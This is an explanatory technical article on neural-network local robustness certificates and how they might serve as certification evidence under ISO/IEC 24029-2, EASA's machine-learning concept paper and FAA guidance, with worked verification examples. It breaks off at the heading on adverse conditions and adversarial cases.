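# Local robustness certificates as evidence in ISO/IEC 24029-2 and aviation certification guidance

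## Local robustness and how aircraft systems are approved

A neural network is locally robust at a given input if its output stays the same, or within a specified tolerance, for every input in a defined set around that one. Software tools can sometimes prove this mathematically, and the proof is called a local robustness certificate. Aircraft makers and regulators are interested in these certificates because the usual evidence for airborne software, mainly code review and tests against written requirements, is poorly suited to trained networks.

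The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 24029-2 in 2023 as part 2 of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. It sets out a methodology for assessing robustness with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software or hardware behaves as specified. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, has drafted guidance on machine learning. Judging what a robustness certificate is worth under the standard or the guidance requires knowing what the proof covers and how an authority approves an aircraft system.

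### What the property covers

A neural network is a function f that turns a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another list of numbers. Training sets the network's parameters, called weights, from example data. A classifier outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the label. A regressor outputs an estimate of a quantity, such as the hours of life left in a bearing.

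For a classifier, local robustness at an input x with radius r means that f gives the same label as at x to every x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) follows common practice in using the max norm, which is the largest change in any one coordinate. The max-norm ball of radius r around an image contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most r. Sensor noise is one practical reason to care about such changes.

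For a regressor the definition needs a tolerance as well: |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ. (Many papers use ε for the input radius instead, so it pays to check the letters.)

A robust network is not necessarily correct. A network that labelled every image "runway" would be robust everywhere but useless. Definitions of robustness differ on whether the label must be correct. *On the Extreme Variance* compares the label of x′ with the network's own label at x, whereas *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) requires every x′ to receive the correct class of the original sample. The stricter definition needs a trustworthy label for x, which must come from outside the proof.

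Global robustness concerns a whole domain of inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) defines it over a box-shaped input space, with a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate, and requires any two inputs that are close together to have outputs that are close together. A safety engineer would much rather have this property than local robustness, but it is far harder to prove because a tool has to compare two runs of the network over all possible pairs of inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that existing tools can handle thousands of neurons for local robustness but at most tens for global robustness. Strict global robustness also fails for practically any classifier that uses more than one label, because two inputs on either side of the border between classes can be arbitrarily close and still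 get different labels. Researchers therefore weaken the property, for example by counting only inputs on which the network is confident.

The set of changed inputs, or perturbation set, need not be a ball. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as one condition on the input and one on the output, and the verifier must show that every input meeting the first yields an output meeting the second. The input condition can describe rotations or brightness changes, provided that they can be expressed mathematically.

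The choice of set matters because a certificate for a small max-norm radius may not cover even a modest rotation of an image. Suppose an image has a sharp black-and-white edge and pixel values from 0 to 1. Rotating it by a few degrees turns some pixels from fully black to fully white. A max-norm ball around the original image must therefore have a radius of at least 1 to contain the rotated one. A ball that large contains every possible image, so no useful classifier could be robust on it.

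### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs and one output,

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The label is A if f is positive and B if it is not. At the point (1, 0.5) the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the label is A.

Interval arithmetic, the cheapest way to look for a proof, pushes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. In a max-norm ball of radius r around the point, x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.5 − 2r and 1.5 + 2r, and x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.5 − 2r and 0.5 + 2r. Pairing the smallest first term with the largest second term gives a lower bound on the output of

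(1.5 − 2r) − (0.5 + 2r) = 1 − 4r.

The bound is positive for every r below 0.25, which proves label A for the whole ball.

At r = 0.3 the bound drops to −0.2, but no input in the ball produces that value, because the first term reaches its minimum and the second its maximum at different values of x₁ (0.7 and 1.3). Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the inputs the two terms share, so its result here is inconclusive.

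An exact analysis does better. Where x₁ is at least x₂, f simplifies to 2x₂, which is never below 0.4 in this ball. Where x₁ is smaller than x₂, the second term is zero and f = x₁ + x₂, which is never below 0.9. Label A therefore holds throughout the ball at r = 0.3, and the same reasoning applies to every r below 0.5. At r = 0.6 the ball contains the point (1, −0.1), where f = 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and the label is B. This counterexample disproves robustness at that radius.

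Verification tools return the same three answers, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive result. A tool is *sound* if it never reports a proof of something false. It is *complete* if, given enough time and memory, it always finishes with a proof or a counterexample. Interval arithmetic is sound because its ranges may be too wide but never too narrow. It is incomplete, as the case of r = 0.3 shows. An inconclusive answer is not evidence against the network, since a more precise tool may still find a proof.

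*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes how researchers can make such bounds complete by using them inside branch and bound, a procedure that splits a problem it cannot settle into smaller ones and computes bounds for each. In the example, one cut at x₁ = 1 is enough for r = 0.3, because interval arithmetic then gives a lower bound of 0.1 on each half of the ball. The work grows as the radius approaches the true limit. With equal strips along x₁, the method needs ten strips at r = 0.45 and fifty at r = 0.49.

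Real networks have many more directions in which to cut. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that complete verifiers struggle with deep networks because their running time is exponential, while incomplete verifiers struggle because they lose precision. Small networks avoid both problems. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm for a Spatial Use Case* (2025), the solver Marabou always reached a conclusive answer on networks with a single layer of ten ReLU neurons.

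Soundness has a limit that matters for aircraft, because the usual proof concerns a network that computes with exact real numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) separates this theoretical network from the deployed one, which uses floating-point arithmetic and rounds its results. If the proof leaves only a small margin, rounding errors could exceed it. A similar doubt applies to any conversion between the trained model and the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft or ground hardware.

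### How an authority decides that a system is safe enough

Authorities approve aircraft and equipment, and they review a neural network as part of a system. The applicant, the company seeking approval, starts with a safety assessment. Its engineers list the ways each function could fail, work out the effect on the aircraft and the people aboard, and grade the severity. For large airplanes in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) pairs each grade with an allowable probability. The last column of the table adds the development assurance level (DAL) usually assigned to that grade under industry standards.

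| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | Usual DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the airplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to perform reliably | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
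| Minor | Slight loss of margin or rise in workload | On the order of 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

A catastrophic condition must also never follow from a single failure, however unlikely that failure is.

These probabilities suit parts that break or wear out. But a design mistake is present in every copy of the product from the first flight, and nobody can sensibly assign it a rate per hour. The FAA therefore distinguishes errors from failures. Engineers used to catch errors by testing a system exhaustively, and they still can if the system is simple. For a complex system, according to the circular, they may be unable to determine all the states or to run all the tests required.

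The substitute is development assurance, which is all the planned and systematic work that shows, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work has to be, and the development assurance level (DAL) expresses the required rigour as a letter. Because a DAL grades the rigour of the work, meeting it does not establish a measured failure rate.

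The applicant is given a list of objectives, each stating what the applicant must show. A means of compliance (MOC) is a way of showing it that the authority may accept. If an objective called for evidence that small input changes do not disrupt a network's output, one MOC might be tests with added noise, and another might be a set of local robustness certificates.

### Rules, guidance and standards

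The legal force of any such objective depends on the kind of document that contains it. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)* explains that two layers of the European system are binding. The European Parliament and the Council adopt the first, the Basic Regulation, and the European Commission adopts the second, the implementing rules. EASA issues a third layer of certification specifications, acceptable means of compliance (AMC) and guidance material, none of which is binding. However, authorities must treat an applicant who follows an AMC as complying with the law. An applicant who takes another route has to demonstrate compliance independently.

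The American system is similar. Applicants must comply with Section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, but following the circular on how to meet it is voluntary, and the FAA says it will consider other methods that an applicant proposes.

Industry standards also become routes to approval when an authority accepts them. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, gives the example of DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. An international committee wrote it, and it became a route to approval once the FAA recognised it in an advisory circular and EASA in an AMC. ISO/IEC 24029-2 is a voluntary standard for neural networks in any industry. It would gain comparable standing in aviation only if an authority recognised it or accepted its methods from a particular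 applicant.

EASA's concept papers on AI have even less formal authority. EASA describes the objectives in Issue 2, from 2024, as a first usable set, the accompanying means of compliance as "anticipated", and the document as less than definitive guidance. The agency can still bring this material into an individual certification project through a Certification Review Item, a document specific to that project. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in a Notice of Proposed Amendment, and EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper.

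### Why the usual software evidence falls short

DO-178C relies on traceability. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that developers must trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code, so that each line has a purpose and no requirement is missed. Reviewers can then read the code and judge whether it meets the requirement.

A neural network's code is mostly generic arithmetic and would look much the same whether the network detected runways or estimated bearing life. The network's behaviour is encoded in its weights. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, describes data and code together as driving the function, where code alone used to. No reviewer can look at a single weight and name the requirement it serves. The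 requirements are also incomplete, because people use machine learning for tasks they cannot spell out as rules, such as recognising a runway in an image.

Neural networks also pose a problem for testing. For conventional software, engineers measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have exercised, and unexercised code indicates a missing test or an unneeded function. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that one test case can reach 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. In the two-input network above, a single run at (1, 0.5) executes all of the arithmetic, with both ReLUs active, but does not show that the label changes when x₂ turns negative.

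Adding more tests has limited value because even a small ball can hold too many images to test. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 values. If each may rise by one grey level, fall by one or stay the same, the ball can hold 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ images, a number with 4,772 digits. A certificate covers all of them, which no test campaign could do. But it covers nothing outside that ball, whereas a good test set samples the whole range of operating conditions. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification* notes that designers seldom care about one ball and would like to understand all the relevant ones. ISO/IEC likewise presents formal methods as a complement to other methods. Statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires formal analysis.

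EASA has responded by keeping requirements-based assurance for the system as a whole and adding a new layer, called learning assurance, for the part that learns. Learning assurance consists of planned activities meant to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the data-driven learning process, and that the result performs, generalises and is robust to a sufficient degree. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that the agency sets the objectives without prescribing tools or methods for meeting them. Applicants can therefore offer proofs as evidence, but they have to justify them. Under Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA will at first accept no machine-learning component that contains items at DAL A or B, because experience is limited and some of the means of compliance for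 the most critical levels do not yet exist.

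## ISO/IEC 24029-2: what the standard defines and requires

An applicant who wants an authority to consider robustness proofs needs a common way of stating what each proof covers. ISO/IEC 24029-2 offers one in 23 pages. Clause 3 defines the terms, clause 5 describes four properties, clause 6 matches methods of proof to kinds of network, and clause 7 covers the network from design to operation. ISO/IEC sells the full text, but the free samples go only as far as clause 6.1.1, and only the headings are public after that.

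The introduction divides the work into three steps. The developer builds a formal model of everything the system can do, states the requirement mathematically, and uses a formal method to check whether the model meets it.

### Domain, stability and sensitivity

A *domain* is the set of possible inputs to a network, described by attributes of its environment. For a system that captures faces, the attributes might include a face size of at least 40 by 40 pixels and a view that shows more than 70% of the face. EASA's nearest equivalent is the operational design domain (ODD), the ranges of operating conditions for which a developer designs a machine-learning component.

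The standard calls a domain bounded if it contains finitely many objects. The set of all 8-bit colour images with n pixels is bounded because it has at most 256³ⁿ members. A max-norm ball of real-valued inputs is bounded in the usual mathematical sense but not in the standard's, because it has infinitely many members. Proofs on such balls are still admissible, since clause 5.2 requires only that each object in a domain be bounded, meaning that a finite number of attributes describes it.

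*Stability* is the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, and *sensitivity* is the extent to which the output varies, so the two definitions are opposites. The notes to the definitions were meant to distinguish the terms by the kind of change involved, with stability concerning noise and sensitivity concerning changes that carry information. For example, a runway detector should be stable when there is a speck on the lens and sensitive to the runway leaving the frame.

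The published note on sensitivity appears to contain a mistake. In the draft that ISO/IEC put to a vote from July to October 2022, sensitivity meant responding to an informative change. The 2023 note describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs" in response to such a change, which contradicts the definition directly above it. The editors had rewritten the notes on stability and sensitivity to the same sentence pattern, and they probably carried over "less likely", which is correct for stability. Anyone who cites the standard on sensitivity should rely on the definition.

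The same edit also introduced an error into another definition. The draft defined a "model", in the context of model checking, as the formal expression of a theory. The published version applies that definition to "model checking", which is a procedure for checking a model. Neither error changes a requirement, but both would be awkward in a safety argument that quotes the standard word for word.

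### The 5-degree rotation and its limits

Clause 5.1 presents robustness specifications as proxies for conditions that vary in use, either naturally or because of an attacker, such as a slight change in a patient's angle in a scanner or a change in the weather in front of a car's cameras. The 2022 draft added that such variations should not normally change the network's *output*, but the published text replaced "output" with *robustness*. A developer could check whether the output changed, but the published wording is close to circular because robustness is the property being assessed.

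The same clause separates local from global properties. A local property starts from a sample input in the test dataset. ISO/IEC gives the example of an image that a network has correctly classified as a car. The property can specify that every image made by rotating the original within 5 degrees also receives the label "car". If R_θ(x) is the image x rotated by θ degrees, the network has to satisfy

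label of f(R_θ(x)) = car, for every θ with |θ| ≤ 5.

This perturbation set is a curve through the space of images, not a ball. Its only parameter is the rotation angle, and its radius is measured in degrees. As the previous section showed, a certificate for pixel noise cannot replace one for rotation. The verification tool has to model the rotation itself, including how software interpolates pixel values between the original grid points. The example also starts from a correct label, so it uses the stricter of the two definitions of robustness.

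The drawback, according to the standard, is that these guarantees are local to the chosen test sample and do not extend to other samples in the dataset. A second photograph of the same car, taken a moment later from slightly further away, needs its own proof. Global properties hold over all possible inputs. The standard describes them as practical where each input has a meaning, as in an air traffic collision avoidance system, because an engineer can write down valid ranges for quantities such as distance and speed but not for an individual pixel in an image. The standard attributes the popularity of local properties to their being easier to specify, which does not show that they are sufficient.

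### A criterion that must hold across a domain

Under clause 5.3.2, a *stability criterion* establishes whether a stability property holds within a specific domain. It is not enough for the property to hold on a set of examples, or on the training or validation data. A local robustness certificate covers every input in a region, so it satisfies the criterion in full if the developer declares that region to be the domain. The domain can be as small as a ball around one test image.

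Clause 5.3.1 also supports this reading. It lets a developer ask either a closed question, whether the variation stays under a threshold, or an open-ended one, what the largest stable domain is. The open-ended question makes sense only if a domain can be smaller than the whole operating range. For example, the two-input network in the previous section is stable on a ball centred on (1, 0.5) exactly when the radius is below 0.5.

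Clause 5.3.2 also describes the stability criterion as well-suited to domains where the expected answer is known to be similar throughout. A runway detector's full operating domain includes images with and without a runway. A useful detector must label these differently, so a stability criterion for a classifier has to apply to a smaller region.

Clause 5.2 recommends that the specification of a domain be sufficient for the system to carry out its task, and a system on an aircraft will encounter inputs outside the ball around any one image. The original ISO/IEC proposal for Part 2 promoted formal methods as a way to prove properties "on whole domains and not just isolated inputs". The published standard uses "domain" both for the range in which a system operates and for the region that a proof covers, so an assessor who receives a claim of conformity has to check which the developer means.

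Local proofs can in principle add up to a proof for an entire domain, if their balls cover it. Suppose a network has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the developer can prove robustness at radius 0.05. Each ball is a square with sides of 0.1, so 100 of them cover the domain. Five inputs would require 100,000 balls, and the 10,000 pixels of a small greyscale image would require 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Covering the domain is therefore realistic for a controller with a handful of sensor inputs but impractical for a camera. In addition, no ball that straddles a border between labels can be proved robust.

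### Sensitivity, relevance and reachability

A stability criterion suits classifiers, and ISO/IEC recommends it for any decision that a neural network makes. A sensitivity criterion suits regression, where some variation in the output is normal and the developer wants to limit it. This criterion is usually a threshold on how much the output may vary for a stated variation in the inputs.

The same network can pass a stability criterion and fail a sensitivity criterion. In the two-input example, with radius 0.3, the output ranges from 0.4 to 1.6 and equals 1 at the centre. The label never changes, so the network passes a stability criterion on its label. If the output were an estimate of some quantity and the allowed variation were 0.5, the network would fail a sensitivity criterion on the same ball.

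*Relevance* concerns which inputs matter most to an output. The developer states an expected order of importance and compares the network's behavior with it, for example by checking whether the pixels that most influence the label "vehicle" lie on the wheels. This can show that a network is right for acceptable reasons, which a robustness proof cannot do. ISO/IEC acknowledges that experts may disagree about the results, since two networks can rank their inputs very differently and both be acceptable. It recommends agreeing in advance on how to settle such disputes and mentions voting as an option.

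*Reachability* concerns a system's behavior over time. A network that steers something affects its own later inputs, so a property of one input and one output may miss a danger that builds up over many steps. The developer models how the environment responds to each action and checks whether the system can reach a set of failure states. If the environment is random, the result is a probability. For an aircraft collision avoidance network, the criterion could be that the aircraft never enters a collision state, given a particular model of the environment. Of the four properties, reachability is the closest to what a safety assessment evaluates, and it depends heavily on the accuracy of the environment model.

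### What is mandatory

In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. By this convention, clause 5 contains only a few requirements.

| Subject | Shall | Should | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Define it by clearly defined attributes | Make it sufficient for the task; train on data representative of use; bound the attributes in the robustness specification | – |
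| Stability | Express a stability property when proving performance under noise; state the input domain, the output space and the expected property | Use it where expected behaviour is regular, and avoid it for chaotic systems | Use it to compare models |
| Sensitivity | State the domain and the thresholds; analyse a whole domain when checking that the network stays bounded | – | Use it to compare models |
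| Relevance | – | Use it for tasks a person can do; state the domain and the expected results, or at least how to evaluate the results | Use it to compare models |
| Reachability | – | Satisfy the criterion for a given set of initial states | – |

To compare networks, the developer must apply the criterion to the same domain with the same objective, and the networks must perform the same task. A supplier cannot properly claim that its network is more robust than a competitor's based on certificates for different perturbation sets.

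Several of these obligations are worded more strictly in the 2023 final text than in the 2022 draft. In the draft, a domain "needs to be" determined by clear attributes "to be of practical use", where the final text uses "shall be". The conditions for comparing networks changed in the same way.

For a local robustness certificate, the core obligation is to state the input domain, the output space and the expected property. A certificate means very little without those details, but a trivial proof can easily satisfy the obligation. In an 8-bit greyscale image with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, neighbouring grey levels are 1/255 apart, or about 0.0039. A ball of radius 0.003 around the image therefore contains no other image that an 8-bit camera can produce. A developer could prove robustness on that ball, state all three items and meet the mandatory wording of clause 5.3.2 without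 showing anything about real camera images. This would go against clause 5.2, which recommends that a domain be sufficient for the task, but a recommendation is not binding even on someone who claims to follow the standard.

### Methods of proof

Clause 6.2 covers solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking. The choice among them depends on the property and the network's architecture (see clause 6.1.1).

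Solvers treat verification as a search for a counterexample. They suit piecewise linear networks, whose output is made of flat pieces joined at edges, as it is with ReLU. One approach, mixed-integer linear programming, replaces each y = ReLU(z) with linear conditions and a switch a that is either 0 or 1. If z lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u, the conditions are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

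Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0, so the conditions reproduce the ReLU exactly. To prove label A in the two-input example, the solver looks for a point in the ball where f ≤ 0. If no such point exists, the label holds throughout the ball. The switches make the problem hard to solve, because 1,000 undecided ReLUs allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, which a solver has to rule out in bulk to finish. Another exact method works for binarized networks, in which all activations are binary. Developers can translate such a network into a Boolean formula whose solutions are the network's valid input-output pairs, then give the formula to a logic solver.

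Interval arithmetic belongs to a family of methods called abstract interpretation. More precise methods in this family push shapes other than boxes through the network and require more computation. ISO/IEC reports that abstract interpretation has been used to prove local robustness for recurrent networks that classify images, audio and motion-sensor data. Recurrent networks carry an internal state from one time step to the next.

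Reachability analysis is the natural method for the reachability property. It repeats the calculation over successive steps of the network and its environment. The standard covers non-deterministic environments in a separate subclause.

Model checking tests whether any state of a formal model violates a specification. A recurrent network can have infinitely many states, so developers may train a finite automaton to imitate it and check the automaton instead. A proof about the automaton applies to the network only as far as the two agree, so it is weaker evidence than a certificate on the network itself.

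Transformers are the hardest to verify of the architectures discussed. Their self-attention layers weight each part of an input by its relation to the others, which multiplies uncertain quantities together and makes the bounds loose. ISO/IEC describes formal methods as applicable to all types of neural network, while acknowledging problems of scale. For large networks, this means little in practice, since a sound tool counts as applied even if it returns only inconclusive results.

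### The life-cycle clauses and the missing radius

Clause 7 covers the use of formal methods at each stage of a network's life cycle. The design headings concern identifying the features a network recognises and checking separability. Verification and validation has two headings, "Covering parts of the input domain" (7.3.2) and "Measuring perturbation impact" (7.3.3). The next stage is deployment, followed by operation, which has subclauses on robustness in a domain of operation and on changes in robustness.

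The headings of 7.3.2 and 7.3.3 bear most directly on certificates, but the free samples don't include the text under them. The first heading fits the idea that developers verify a domain piece by piece, but we can't infer from the headings what either section requires.

More is known about deployment, because ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 refers to clause 7.4 for details of two transformations that can affect robustness when developers fit a network to particular hardware. One changes the arithmetic, for example by lowering numerical precision. The other reorders calculations, which can change the result of a sum because of rounding. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, while 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) gives 0. A compiler that rearranges a network's sums can therefore alter its outputs slightly, which adds to the doubt about whether certificates carry over to the inference model.

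Clauses 1 to 6.1.1 of the standard set no radius, norm or pass mark. The numbers in these clauses are all examples, including the 5 degrees of rotation, a range that the text says a local property "can" specify. The clauses also set no minimum number of test samples to certify and no share of them that must pass.

Clause 7.3.3 probably doesn't set a universal radius, because the standard serves every industry and every type of data, and a radius that suits medical scans would be meaningless for engine vibration. The companion documents also leave such numbers to the user. ISO/IEC's Part 1 describes the statistical evaluation of robustness as case-specific, and the draft of Part 3 repeatedly requires developers to set thresholds for their own task and context. An aviation applicant would then have to derive a radius from another source, such as a sensor's noise specification, and defend it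 to the authority.

### Part 1 and the draft Part 3

Part 1, a 2021 technical report, surveys methods and sets no requirements. It defines robustness as the ability of an AI system to maintain its performance under any circumstances, and a note extends this to hardware failure. Local robustness is a very small part of that. The report sorts methods into three kinds. Statistical methods measure performance on datasets, formal methods prove a property over a domain, and empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement. According to the report, none of them assesses robustness as a whole, so evaluators have to combine the partial indicators that each provides.

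The report also describes a workflow in which evaluators state the robustness goals and choose metrics, plan and run the tests, analyse and interpret the results, and decide whether the system has met the goals. If it has not, they return to an earlier step. A formal proof is one possible kind of test in this workflow, and evaluators set the goal before attempting it. This order matters for certificates, because a developer who computes the largest provable radius and then adopts it as the goal has learned something about the network but has not tested it against an independent requirement.

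Part 3 covers statistical methods. The draft dates from December 2025, and ISO/IEC had closed the vote on it by June 2026. The draft defines stability more narrowly than Part 2, as the ability to produce an invariant output under *specified* perturbations, which is almost exactly the property a local certificate proves. It also describes Part 2 as showing how formal methods can demonstrate that a system maintains performance under "locally varying conditions", and presents statistics as the way to explore those conditions more widely.

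In one of the draft's methods, the evaluator estimates the probability that a randomly chosen input in a region changes the output, and accepts the network if the estimate is below a critical value set in advance. A certificate instead proves that no input in the region changes the output. With plain random sampling, n trials without a failure support a 95% confidence bound of about 3/n, so showing that the probability is below one in a million takes about three million trials. The draft cites techniques for simulating rare events that reduce this number. It also acknowledges that statistical approaches are not sound. An attacker needs only one bad input, and sampling may never find it if it is improbable.

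In other respects the draft goes further than the public part of the formal-methods standard. Developers must identify and document risks to robustness and justify their thresholds. During verification they must consider each perturbation separately where possible and also test meaningful combinations. For example, a camera network might be tested with low light and sensor noise together. The draft also addresses inputs from outside the intended domain, for which a local certificate around an in-domain test image provides no evidence.

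### Standing in Europe

In July 2026, ISO/IEC still listed the first edition of Part 2, published in 2023. According to its foreword, the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, SC 42, prepared it with JTC 21, the AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, under a technical cooperation agreement. Arnault Ioualalen, the editor of all the documents in the series, is chief executive of Numalis, which also took part in EASA's MLEAP research project.

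Part 2 seems to have stalled before adoption as a European standard, which is a separate step. In *PWI NWIP adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2*, the British Standards Institution (BSI) invited comments on a proposal to adopt the text while it was still an approved draft. BSI had circulated the 2022 draft as BS EN ISO/IEC 24029-2, in which "EN" denotes a European standard, but published the final version as BS ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023, without the "EN". Denmark and Norway have national versions identical to the ISO/IEC text, also without it. According to its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, the European edition was still at a preliminary stage in December 2024, with no recorded progress since January 2023. Part 1, the overview, has been adopted in Europe as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), a technical report approved in December 2023.

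The difference has legal consequences under the EU AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system that conforms to a *harmonised* standard, meaning a European standard written at the Commission's request and referenced in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. An international standard with no European edition cannot provide that presumption.

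Expectations about which document will be harmonised have shifted. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025) expected the published European version of Part 1 to be harmonised. This was doubtful because Part 1 is a technical report and contains no requirements for a provider to meet. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) instead expects accuracy and robustness under Article 15 to be covered by prEN 18229-2, a new standard that was still in preparation as of April 2026. The paper says the harmonised standards will probably offer procedures for accuracy to support compliance but leave the key choices to providers, subject to later legal assessment. If the standards treat robustness similarly, they will not set a required radius either.

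Article 15 would affect aircraft makers only indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. The detailed requirements for an aviation applicant therefore come from the aviation rules and from EASA.

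## EASA's concept paper: objectives for stability and robustness

EASA says in Issue 2 of its concept paper that it follows the work of SC 42 and JTC 21, the committees that prepared ISO/IEC 24029-2, but none of the paper's objectives on stability and robustness cites the standard. EASA uses each term in its own sense. Stability concerns small fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, and so is close to local robustness, while robustness concerns adverse conditions, such as fog, rare situations and attacks. EASA discusses formal methods under robustness and under converting the network for use on the aircraft, although one would expect to find robustness proofs under stability.

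Issue 2 of the concept paper has 283 pages. Waller dates it to 6 March 2024 in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. Objectives with the prefix LM concern the learning process, and those with the prefix IMP concern implementation.

| Objective | What the applicant should verify | Evidence EASA anticipates | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Stability of the learning algorithm | Analysis of disturbances during training | Not mentioned |
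| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model over the whole ODD | Verification cases with expected perturbations, such as sensor noise | Not mentioned |
| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions | Test cases inside and outside the ODD, plus adversarial cases | "Promising", but apparently limited to local evaluations |
| LM-14 | Generalisation bounds | Results on the test data | Not mentioned |
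| LM-16 | Completeness of the work on the trained model | Coverage checks, including the whole ODD for stability | Not mentioned |
| IMP-06 | That conversion has not harmed the model's properties | Specific verification methods | Given as an example of such methods |
| IMP-09 | Stability of the inference model | As for LM-12 | Not mentioned |
| IMP-10 | Robustness of the inference model in adverse conditions | Test cases inside and outside the ODD | Not mentioned |

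### Who sets the radius

An earlier objective, LM-02, covers the size of the perturbations. Before training, the applicant writes down the metrics for stability and robustness and the acceptable level of each. EASA leaves the values to the applicant because they depend on the use case, and adds only that the level of perturbation "should be representative of the ODD". No objective from LM-01 to IMP-12 gives a number for this level.

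Suppose a camera's noise is independent from pixel to pixel and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one grey level. In an image of 10,000 pixels, the largest error stays below about 5.3 grey levels in 999 frames out of 1,000. A max-norm certificate would need a radius of 5.3/255, or about 0.021, to cover those frames. If the noise is three times as strong at dusk, the radius rises to about 0.063. An ODD that includes dusk therefore implies more than one radius, and certificates computed for midday noise would have too small a radius for dusk.

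The same ball also contains images in which all 10,000 pixels have shifted by five levels in the most damaging directions, which random noise practically never produces. A network can therefore handle the noise well and still not qualify for the certificate. An applicant who commits to certificates under LM-02 has chosen a stricter test than the sensor's noise requires.

### Stability in training and in operation

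LM-11 and LM-12 both concern stability. A learning algorithm takes a training dataset D and produces a network f. Under LM-11, the applicant analyses whether a slightly different dataset D′ would produce a network that behaves much like f. Under LM-12, the applicant analyses whether f itself is stable when its input varies.

EASA's examples of disturbances in the training data are replaced data points, added noise and labelling errors, all taken from the report it wrote with Daedalean in 2020. Issue 2 adds the random starting values of the weights, the optimisation method and the tuning of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of layers. A certificate doesn't address any of these disturbances, because it holds for one set of weights and retraining produces another. A developer could train twenty networks, try to certify each at the same inputs and compare the results. The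 comparison, rather than any single proof, would be useful evidence for LM-11, as the title of *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* indicates.

LM-12 is the objective closest to local robustness. Written as a formula, a strict reading would be

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in the ODD and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ.

Because x ranges over the whole ODD, this condition is strict global robustness, which fails at the borders between labels. LM-12 contains no exception for these borders. An applicant would have to define an exception or apply the condition to an output that varies smoothly, such as the estimated position of a runway corner.

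The anticipated means of compliance is more practical because it uses a finite number of verification cases, spread throughout the ODD. These should include nominal cases, singular points, and edge and corner cases. An edge case is usually extreme in one respect, such as a very low sun, and a corner case in several at once, such as a low sun over a wet runway. A developer who certified only clear, well-lit images would therefore miss situations that EASA lists by name, and these are probably the ones where the network has the least margin and proofs are hardest to obtain.

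EASA doesn't say whether a certificate could serve as one of these cases. The wording of LM-12 leaves room for it, because "verification" in aviation covers reviews and analyses as well as tests, whereas LM-13 uses the narrower term "test cases". EASA also reports from a joint study with Collins Aerospace that formal methods can help assess a model's stability as well as its robustness, so it would be a mistake to read their absence from LM-12 as a rejection. But an applicant who relied on them there would have to justify that use without support from the concept paper.

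### Adverse conditions and adversarial cases

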